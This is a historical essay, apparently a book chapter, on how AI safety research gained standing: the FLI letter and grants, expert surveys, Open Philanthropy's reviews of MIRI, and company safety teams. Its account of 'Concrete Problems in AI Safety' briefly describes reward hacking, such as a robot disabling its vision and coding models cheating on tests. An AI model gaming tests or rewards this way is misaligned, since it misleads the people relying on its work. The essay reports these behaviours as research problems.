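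The letter they signed was mild. It says that AI is making steady progress and could bring huge benefits, and it recommends research on making AI "robust and beneficial", so that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or extinction. A longer document on research priorities that came with the letter does discuss an intelligence explosion and cites some of MIRI's papers. But Horvitz signed the letter, and a person could do so while still agreeing with everything in the AAAI panel's report.

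The thousands of signatures are therefore good evidence that AI researchers accepted safety as a proper research topic, but almost no evidence of what those researchers thought about Yudkowsky's arguments. The letter cites the AAAI panel as a forerunner and doesn't mention the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky still fared better than the phrenologist Combe. CSER's announcement lists him with Bostrom and Muehlhauser under "AI safety researchers", so a Cambridge centre gave him a professional title in a field that nobody had a degree in.

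### Musk's grants and Russell's centre

After the conference, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited proposals and received nearly 300. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the first round had about $6 million of Musk's money. Open Philanthropy thought this would leave too many good proposals unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. On 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 grants.

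The projects varied widely. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI got a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Russell and Christiano led projects on how machines could learn what people value. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI systems that explain their decisions. Others studied unemployment or autonomous weapons. A university department that would never have hired anyone to work on Friendly AI could accept such a grant without embarrassment.

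Open Philanthropy thought the review panel had judged proposals on their quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing safety field. However, its adviser Dario Amodei sat on the panel, and Daniel Dewey of FHI, who helped run the competition, was a friend of one of the staff who decided on the grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and several others, including that MIRI's new director, Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

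Researchers can apply for money without believing the funder's argument. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, received a grant to study how AI could make ethical decisions. The following year, in the essay *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) wrote that AI researchers did not yet see how to usefully address superintelligence. Bostrom had anticipated this problem. In May 2015, Open Philanthropy (2015) recorded his view that it would be more useful for researchers new to the subject to learn the safety literature and develop ideas from it than for existing AI researchers to "rebrand their long-standing work" as safety research.

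After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more concerned about that. The Future of Life Institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme, and its grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy believed the grants had increased the "perceived legitimacy" of AI safety research but was unsure by how much. It considered four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway.

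The clearest benefit came through Russell, who was in a position to influence a public funder in a way that MIRI's staff were not, however good their arguments were. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic computer science, contacted him partly because of the open letter. He argued that one of the foundation's calls for proposals should include language like that of the Future of Life Institute's competition. Open Philanthropy concluded that professors like Russell had more influence on public funders than it had thought.

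In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He was probably the prominent AI researcher closest to the Singularity Institute's original position. He had written that machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems" if they were more capable than people, and he credited Omohundro and Bostrom with explaining why. His website listed MIRI among the organisations already working on the question. He also compared AI safety to containment in nuclear fusion research, which fusion researchers regard as a central problem of their own field. He expected AI researchers to come to see control the same way, in which case safety would no longer be a concern that outsiders brought to AI.

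Russell adopted the institute's problem more than its methods. His group worked on machines that infer what people want from their behaviour, which has much more in common with ordinary machine learning than the Löbian obstacle does. Yudkowsky had started working on the problem without a doctorate, but the centre could train doctoral students, so people could then earn one at a leading university for this work.

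### Counting experts

As more famous people expressed concern, critics became stricter about whose concern mattered. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, remembered that around 2007 people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk. After Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates voiced concern, critics objected that none of them was an AI researcher. Magazine articles quoted Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google and Baidu, and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, to show that real experts were not worried.

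In May 2015 Alexander responded to these lists with his own. He limited it to AI researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both. Each had to be either a full professor at a good university with highly cited papers or a respected scientist in industry. He found ten living researchers, including Russell, McAllester, Legg and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a program by reward). He also added Good and Alan Turing.

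The list disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher took the subject seriously. It can't show how common the view was, because Alexander looked only for people who held it. His criteria also let in people with quite different opinions, such as Hans Moravec and Sutton, who were not asking for Friendly AI. Moravec expected robots to replace humans and welcomed it. Sutton thought that people would inevitably become less important, and wanted institutions that would make the change go well.

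A reader objected that people who expect great things from AI are more likely to become AI researchers, just as optimists about life on Mars may be more likely to study Mars. Alexander replied that critics who dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant have ruled out trusting anyone. Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. As in 2000, nobody had experience with the machines in question, so no group's opinion could settle the matter.

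Alexander also argued that sceptics and believers hardly disagreed, since both thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. LeCun considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant but still wanted people to think about it and establish guidelines. Alexander's argument holds for the mild position in the open letter. He conceded that he saw less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers understood the possibility of a very fast takeoff. That possibility was a large part of the institute's reason for starting early.

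There was still considerable resistance among AI researchers when Bostrom spoke at AAAI's conference in Phoenix in early 2016. Conitzer, who attended, thought him the most controversial speaker in recent memory. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. In a panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni, director of the Allen Institute for AI and a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, got a laugh by remarking that the talk contained no data. He quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and asked what experiment could test for one.

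Conitzer attributed the hostility to the field's history. AI researchers had made careless promises in earlier decades, lost funding and respect when they failed to deliver, and slowly recovered by working on narrow problems with measurable results. They now avoided anything that looked like hype. Money was also a factor. During the conference, somebody at another scientific meeting called for 10% of AI research funding to go to studying AI's effects on society, and Conitzer did not expect this to improve his colleagues' opinion of the people raising concerns.

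Etzioni then collected some data. In March 2016 AAAI sent his anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 who replied:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
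| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In September, Etzioni published these figures in *MIT Technology Review*. The headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon, so a fellow who expected superintelligence later than that could not regard it as a present danger.

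In a reply, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, objected mainly that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as unconcerned, although he was one of the best-known people in the field who worried about AI. Bostrom also expected superintelligence later than most of the experts in his own surveys did. Dafoe and Russell suggested that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. They added that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

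They preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers because it did include a question about consequences. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is much better evidence on the disputed point, but only 29 of the 100 responded, and people who take such questions seriously may be more likely to respond.

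Etzioni's poll has a similar weakness, since 113 of the 193 fellows did not reply. The share of all fellows who would have said "never" could be anywhere from 10% to 69%. The answer "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2500, and a person could choose it out of fear or indifference. The fellows knew a great deal about building AI systems, but forecasting them decades ahead is a different skill. Conitzer pointed out that most of the field had dismissed neural networks until a few years earlier.

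The poll is still decent evidence that few senior researchers expected superintelligence soon, and some newspaper readers in 2016 may have had the opposite impression. It also gives some support to Karnofsky's old worry that research done so far ahead might turn out to be irrelevant. But Bostrom had not said that superintelligence was close, so the poll did not contradict him.

MIRI took no part in the exchange. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky or one of his colleagues would probably have had to answer Etzioni, and critics could easily have asked what they knew about AI. That objection was ineffective against the co-author of the standard textbook. Etzioni responded on 2 November and apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should assess statements about AI risk with data, and that his article had offered some.

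## Open Philanthropy's reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016 and 2017

Professors could agree with Russell that advanced AI might be dangerous without thinking that MIRI's mathematics would help. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to fund MIRI and needed an opinion on the mathematics. MIRI had few peers who could judge it, since hardly anybody else worked on the same problems, so Open Philanthropy put together its own panel.

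### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky on GiveWell's blog in 2010 and had since worked at FHI, led the investigation. MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results that it considered its most noteworthy of the previous 18 months. Four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove, and the fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to learn what further new staff would contribute. This also kept out older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who was now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors.

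The outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, judged whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they helped anyone understand reasoning with limited computing power. Open Philanthropy left the question of whether the work would make AI safer to its four technical advisors, whom MIRI (2016) lists as Christiano of Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of these advisors read each paper. Daniel Dewey separately spent his 100 hours on the whole research agenda and talked to MIRI's staff many times. At the end, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

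Using outside reviewers was a sensible way to judge work without established peers, because they could assess the proofs without having any opinion about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy also asked them to judge the work on a familiar scale, for example whether a graduate student in their department could have made comparable progress in a month, or whether only a few people in the field could have done it in six months.

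Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. This left one large gap in the design, since MIRI thought logical induction more impressive than its older work.

### What the reviewers wrote

*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) contains the reviews of the three papers that had public versions. These reviews are much more informative than the summary in the grant announcement.

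The outside reviewer admired Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on the proof checker HOL. Its motivating example is again a program that has to approve its own successors. Fallenstein and Kumar built a prototype that can reason about a series of successors, whose length depends on how many extremely large infinite sets one assumes to exist. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had done this before in a general-purpose logic on a computer. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, and the reviewer found it hard to predict whether it would work on one.

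Both advisors who read this paper wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. One thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than most safety research, because they expected future AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb rather than by proof. The other considered it about as promising as the other safety proposals they had seen.

*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant and three colleagues, is an earlier attempt to make a reasoner's probabilities consistent with logic. One professor did not find the results particularly interesting. The algorithm takes "double-exponential" time, roughly 2 to the power 2^n steps to reach stage n. For n = 10, that number has more than 300 digits. The professor also suspected that a user who stopped early could not find out how close the current probability was to the final one. After a quick look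 at two or three other MIRI papers, the professor wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The professor was enthusiastic about the general area but unexcited by the particular problems MIRI had chosen, and advised taking that lack of excitement with a huge grain of salt because the look had been so quick.

Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. No computer can carry out the existing theories of ideal reasoning, however long it runs, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. He and the professor agreed about the algorithm but not about what to compare it with. In an established field, authors and reviewers mostly agree on the comparison before the review starts.

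One advisor's objection was more directly about safety. A program that misses a pattern can be safe if its confidence is suitably low. A program that meets the paper's condition could still assign certainty to something it has not proved, as long as more computing time would eventually correct it. The advisor preferred research on known faults in working systems. For example, a popular learning algorithm systematically overestimated how good its situation was, and researchers had recently found a fix. The advisor also thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the paper.

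*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* got the worst reviews. It is about predicting the results of long computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought that an expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps another month or two to write a correct proof. Their estimates differed by a factor of ten or more, even though both were qualified and the paper belonged to an established part of machine learning. They also disagreed about earlier research. One considered the setting so new that there was little to build on, while the other listed nine relevant papers and theses, some of which MIRI's authors had missed.

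The reviewer with the longer list also found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. Soares, who had written before the review that he would be quite surprised if anybody found serious technical flaws, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use a simple standard method, and Soares pointed to an example in the paper constructed to show that method failing. Peer reviewers often improve a paper while overlooking something in it, as this one did.

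### The panel's verdict

The reviewers considered the work nontrivial but unimpressive, with the clear exception of the paper on HOL. Their opinions of *Optimal Predictors*, an unpublished draft by Vadim Kosoy, were very mixed. Open Philanthropy said the work was about what one might expect from an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student over one to three years.

The estimated output was small for an organisation that had spent $1.65 million in 2015, but the estimate covers only the reviewed work, which MIRI had selected partly to show what its newer staff could do. The estimate compared MIRI with a student working "without a supervisor", and the advisors thought that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. Part of what MIRI lacked was the help that researchers normally get while earning a credential. A supervisor knows the literature, the usual notation and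 the usual mistakes, and the reviewers complained about all three. Soares admitted that the notation in the paper on delays was more unusual than it needed to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield".

The advisors generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI, though some thought it might help. They agreed strongly that this work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning (the training of large neural networks) led to transformative AI within 20 years. AI has since advanced mainly through deep learning, which so far counts in the advisors' favour. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and was not confident that it fully understood the research.

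### MIRI's prediction

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. This was good practice, because it made it harder for either side to reinterpret the results afterwards. Soares gave these probabilities for the outsiders' verdicts, which he warned he had not thought about very hard:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | One review, very favourable |
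| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer impressed |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisors |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both reviews unfavourable |

MIRI also predicted that reviewers were fairly unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

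If MIRI was right about that, the unfavourable reviews were weak evidence. Suppose that reviewers would dislike 80% of MIRI's good papers and 90% of its poor ones. An unfavourable review would multiply the odds that a paper is good by 8/9, which hardly changes them. A favourable review would double the odds, because reviewers would like 20% of the good papers and 10% of the poor ones. On these invented but reasonable numbers, Open Philanthropy should have mostly ignored the unfavourable reviews and paid attention to any favourable one.

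There are reasons to doubt that MIRI was right, though. An institute that had achieved nothing would have made the same prediction, so its coming true is not evidence that the research was good. The outside reviewer of the paper on HOL understood it and thought highly of it, even though it barely mentioned AI safety. Outsiders could evidently recognise good work from MIRI when it belonged to an existing subfield. Some of the criticism, such as identifying a gap in a proof, also did not depend on understanding MIRI's purposes.

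Soares himself agreed with "pretty much all" of the review that mentioned "a day or two". He did not find either of Garrabrant's two papers compelling by itself. He was interested in how the simplest way of respecting logic, in one paper, did not fit with the simplest way of learning from patterns, in the other. Trying to combine them had led to logical induction. An outsider who received only one of the papers had little chance of seeing this, so MIRI's complaint was fair on this point, though MIRI had chosen what to send.

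The complaint is harder to assess when it concerns the agenda's relevance. Dewey remained unpersuaded after many conversations with MIRI's staff. Perhaps a person needs years to appreciate such work, but a funder can't tell whether that is true or the work has little value. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to find out.

### Why MIRI got $500,000

With $1.5 million a year for two years, MIRI could have hired four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against this mainly because of its reservations about the research. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, for reasons that mostly had little to do with the five results:

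- Its assessment might be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.
- MIRI was unusually pessimistic about making AI safe, and it seemed useful for somebody in the field to concentrate on how the standard approaches could fail.
- Some of MIRI's researchers were starting on a second agenda, closer to machine learning, that might turn out better.
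- MIRI had described the problem of giving an AI the right values early and in detail. The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some support.
- Its senior staff had spent so much time on the review that part of the money was compensation for it.

Open Philanthropy thought it could have defended giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the figure it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude". The amount was similar to what it expected to give good academic groups, though not the very best. It did not consider MIRI's research alone worth as much as theirs, but said that MIRI's other contributions made up a good part of the difference.

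Readers need the funder's whole explanation to interpret a grant like this, and most people hear only the amount. MIRI openly told supporters in its announcement that the grant "isn't a full endorsement", described the reviews as "generally negative" and linked to them. But the grant was also the largest MIRI had ever received, and somebody who saw only the headline would reasonably have concluded that a careful funder had examined MIRI's research and liked it.

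Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. It was funding MIRI partly for having drawn attention to the problem, even though it believed MIRI had put some experts off working on it.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

On 6 September 2016, the day MIRI announced the grant, Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). It summarises a longer Open Philanthropy essay, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, on how his views had changed since his 2012 critique.

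In 2012 he had assumed that a subject this important would have a community of credentialed experts. MIRI's staff did not seem to be those experts, and the people who might be were not endorsing MIRI. He thought the most likely explanation was that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to publish them. He guessed that the counterargument was something like his own distinction between tools and agents.

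Karnofsky then looked for the counterarguments for several years without finding them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss them. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, since its message was so close to MIRI's. Instead it got a good deal of positive attention, including from Russell. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and no AI researcher he came across used the argument about tools. The Puerto Rico conference convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist, though he did not read its open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom.

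He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI and that nobody clearly qualified as an expert. He knew of no one who had clearly thought more about the issues than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

Karnofsky had predicted what the experts would say once someone got their attention, and he was wrong. That is a good reason to stop treating their silence as a refutation, but a weaker reason to trust the people who had thought about the subject the most. Karnofsky moved partly toward trusting them. He now gave more weight to arguments that were popular among effective altruists, whom he described as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a "peer group", and he thought that successful machine learning researchers had often not had the time or inclination to reflect on such risks. But people can think about a question for a long time and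 still be wrong, especially if they mostly discuss it with one another.

He did not extend this trust to everything MIRI did. In the same month, his organisation, which funded MIRI, credited it with recognising the danger of AI as an important problem before almost anybody else, but published serious doubts about its attempts to solve that problem.

### One reviewer and $3.75 million

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It had not planned to reassess MIRI in depth until a year later. The grant provided two and a half times as much per year as before, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

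Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for making a larger grant to MIRI in 2017. It had made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. It had also received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction from a machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors and by the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's research.

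Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research because of most of its advisors' opinions and arguments. It claimed only that there was now a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A single enthusiastic review from an excellent researcher is decent evidence for such a modest claim, because it shows that somebody who knew the alternatives could study the result and be impressed. The review did not contradict the outside reviewers of 2016, none of whom had seen logical induction. The review also gave some support to MIRI's statement, at the time of the first grant, that the papers the reviewers disliked had been steps towards something better.

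The evidence has weaknesses, however. Open Philanthropy did not say how many such researchers it had consulted. If ten of them each had a 10% chance of being greatly impressed by a result of no real value, the chance that at least one would be is about 65%. Qualified reviewers can disagree widely, as the two outsiders did about the paper on delays. Open Philanthropy also gave the reviewer's qualifications but not the reviewer's name or arguments, so outsiders had to rely on the credentials of somebody they couldn't identify. Academic journals also keep reviewers anonymous, but they publish the paper and don't usually let one enthusiastic report overrule several doubtful ones.

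Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab on this basis alone. Its other reasons were MIRI's history, its thoughtfulness and the values the two organizations shared, all of which had also been reasons for the first grant.

### A small circle

Nearly everyone who judged MIRI's relevance already belonged to the small group who took AI risk seriously. Christiano had attended MIRI's first research workshop and written papers with its staff. Beckstead and Dewey had both worked at FHI. Beckstead also shared a house with Karnofsky, who considered his changing social circle a relatively minor influence on his views. According to an earlier Open Philanthropy report, Amodei and Steinhardt had advised the organization for some time and had joined Karnofsky at a meeting with MIRI in 2013. Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, was by then an analyst at GiveWell.

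Only someone who has thought about AI risk can judge whether a piece of mathematics would reduce it, and in 2016 most people who had thought about it at length knew MIRI. Open Philanthropy therefore relied on people it trusted to identify other people it could trust. In 2017 it described its decisive reviewer partly by citing an advisor's opinion of them. If all these people shared a mistake, such as overestimating the danger, this procedure would probably not have caught it.

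But the insiders were as unimpressed as the outsiders by most of the papers, and they said so in print. Some of their ties may even have worked against MIRI. All four advisors had just written a paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed a different research programme based on machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had said that it wanted to fund work of that kind. So the advisors were comparing MIRI's agenda with alternatives that included their own. It's hard to say whether their ties biased them more for MIRI or against it.

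The eight outsiders were a real check on the mathematics, but Open Philanthropy had no equivalent check on its judgment that the mathematics was relevant. It could have reduced the problem by also asking the professors about relevance, after giving them MIRI's best case for it. Most of them would have known little about the subject, but they might have raised objections that the circle had stopped considering.

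### Later grants and the end of the funding

Open Philanthropy's published reasons became shorter, although its last grant was the largest:

| Year | General support | Main reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Detailed review, with strong reservations |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | One very positive review, and less concern about signalling |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Committee vote |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Committee vote |

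Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains how the votes worked. Staff and "trusted outside advisors" who knew the organisations read material from each one, discussed it, and proposed how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged their proposals. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single person's enthusiasm than one officer's judgment would, but it doesn't correct for opinions that the members share. The committee again consisted of people the funder already trusted.

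*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) explains Open Philanthropy's grant in two short paragraphs and refers readers to earlier write-ups for the pros and cons, as Open Philanthropy did again in 2020. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, reports in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) that it paid $6,243,750 of that year's total. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had written that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. The later announcements contain no such case, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee had one or had stopped requiring it. By 2020 they could infer little from a grant to MIRI about anyone's current opinion of its mathematics.

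Open Philanthropy lists no general grant to MIRI after 2020, and it closed the committee in February 2022. It did not publish a final verdict on the research. MIRI (2024) reported that it had not needed to raise money for some time, because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had chosen to scale back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, several times its budget at the time of the first review.

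When MIRI next held a fundraiser, in late 2025, its main work was warning the public and governments about superintelligent AI. It hoped to raise $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave roughly $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds. These donors had to decide whether MIRI was right about the danger and good at explaining it, and they could judge that for themselves much more easily than they could judge a proof about logical uncertainty.

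## Safety teams at AI companies as a source of standing, from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed five problems that safety researchers could study with the learning systems they already had. The four advisors who judged MIRI's mathematics for Open Philanthropy helped write it. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's research group for neural networks. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than a year old that aimed to build advanced AI. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano were doctoral students at Stanford and Berkeley.

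"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared online in 2016 and was never published in a journal or at a conference. It still became one of the best-known papers in the field, and the employers' names on its first page probably helped.

### Old worries about a cleaning robot

The paper is about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

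- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask people about every object it finds.
- Safe exploration: it should try out different ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
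- Distributional shift: it learns habits in an office that would be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the robot the wrong goal. Oversight is difficult when the designers know what they want but can't practically check often enough whether the robot is doing it. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the goal is right, because the robot hasn't learned enough yet.

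Much of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was familiar to readers of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In one example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. Nothing else in the room affects its reward, so it will break a vase to save even a little time. This resembles Bostrom's reasoning about why a superintelligence would take resources that people need. But the paper mostly left out superintelligence. It argued that such "extreme scenarios" were unnecessary for discussing accidents and could lead to imprecise speculation.

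The vase example also shows how they turned a general worry into a research problem. Designers can penalise the robot for breaking vases, but they can't list everything it might break. They could penalise any change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop people from changing anything. They could compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They could also penalise the robot for having influence. One existing measure of influence depends, roughly, on how many outcomes an agent can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot hardly any influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

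"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes its ideas as preliminary. But a graduate student could program a simulated robot, try one of them and see how it fails, without having any opinion about superintelligence. MIRI had hoped to attract mathematicians with problems that also required no such opinion, but far more people had the skills to work on the ones in "Concrete Problems".

Somebody could doubt this agenda's relevance, as the advisors had doubted MIRI's, because a method that works for a cleaning robot may fail for a system more intelligent than its designers. But at least one of the five problems, reward hacking, has since turned up in practice. It is now a familiar fault in AI models that write software, and these models sometimes cheat on a test rather than fix the program.

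### What a company could offer

OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, built up safety teams. In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which presented itself as devoted to safety. People began to treat a job on one of these teams as a sign of expertise.

Jobs on these teams gave researchers standing partly because they were hard to get. Anybody could write on LessWrong, and MIRI had to choose its staff from the few people who wanted to work on its problems. AI companies had more applicants to choose from, partly because they paid well. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The people doing the hiring had also built systems that visibly worked. An official or journalist who couldn't assess a safety researcher could at least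 infer that these people had thought the researcher worth hiring.

Company researchers could also study models that nobody outside had, with computing power that no university could afford. Transformer puts the cost of training a leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models. But access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more access than academics. Outsiders who know only a researcher's employer may therefore overestimate what the researcher has been able to study.

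The companies did not insist on doctorates. In advertisements for research jobs, Anthropic has typically asked for a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. DeepMind has usually asked research scientists for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and research engineers for less. Employers can count published code or papers as "equivalent experience" in place of a degree. However, the advertisements don't show how many people without degrees got the jobs.

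People who got onto the companies' safety teams worked alongside colleagues with strong research records, who could give them something close to the supervision that MIRI's researchers had lacked.

Passing a company's interviews is good evidence that somebody can program and do machine learning research, but much weaker evidence that they have good judgment about superintelligence, because no interviewer knows the right answers.

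### Two careers

Olah is the best-known person to gain this standing without a degree. He left the University of Toronto before graduating, and in 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 to work on their own projects instead of studying. Peter Thiel, who funded the fellowship, was also the Singularity Institute's biggest donor. Olah became known for his blog's unusually clear explanations of neural networks. He joined Google Brain, moved to OpenAI in 2018 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

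He studies interpretability, or what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Much of his early work was on a Google image-recognition network. He and his colleagues generated pictures that strongly activated one part of the network at a time, and concluded that some parts detect curves and others dogs' heads or car wheels. The network was public, so other researchers could repeat the work. In 2017 he also helped found *Distill*, an online machine learning journal with its own peer review, where he helped decide which papers to publish despite having no university credential.

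At Anthropic, his work depended more on his employer. In 2024 his team identified millions of patterns inside one of the company's Claude models, including one that activated when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened this pattern, the model brought the bridge into nearly every answer and sometimes described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version. But only the company had the model's weights, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis on it.

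Some researchers think that Anthropic's support made this branch of interpretability too popular. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to the branch rediscover existing methods.

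Christiano, by contrast, finished his doctorate in theoretical computer science in 2017. He joined OpenAI around the same time and led its work on aligning language models. In 2021 he founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, began as one of ARC's projects. Transformer describes Christiano as head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

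Within the field, Olah's standing was about as high as Christiano's, so a degree was not necessary, although a government office may have cared about Christiano's doctorate. Olah's case doesn't show how likely people like him were to succeed, because hardly anybody writes about those who left university and never got such a job.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, 20 times as much per year as its first grant to MIRI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

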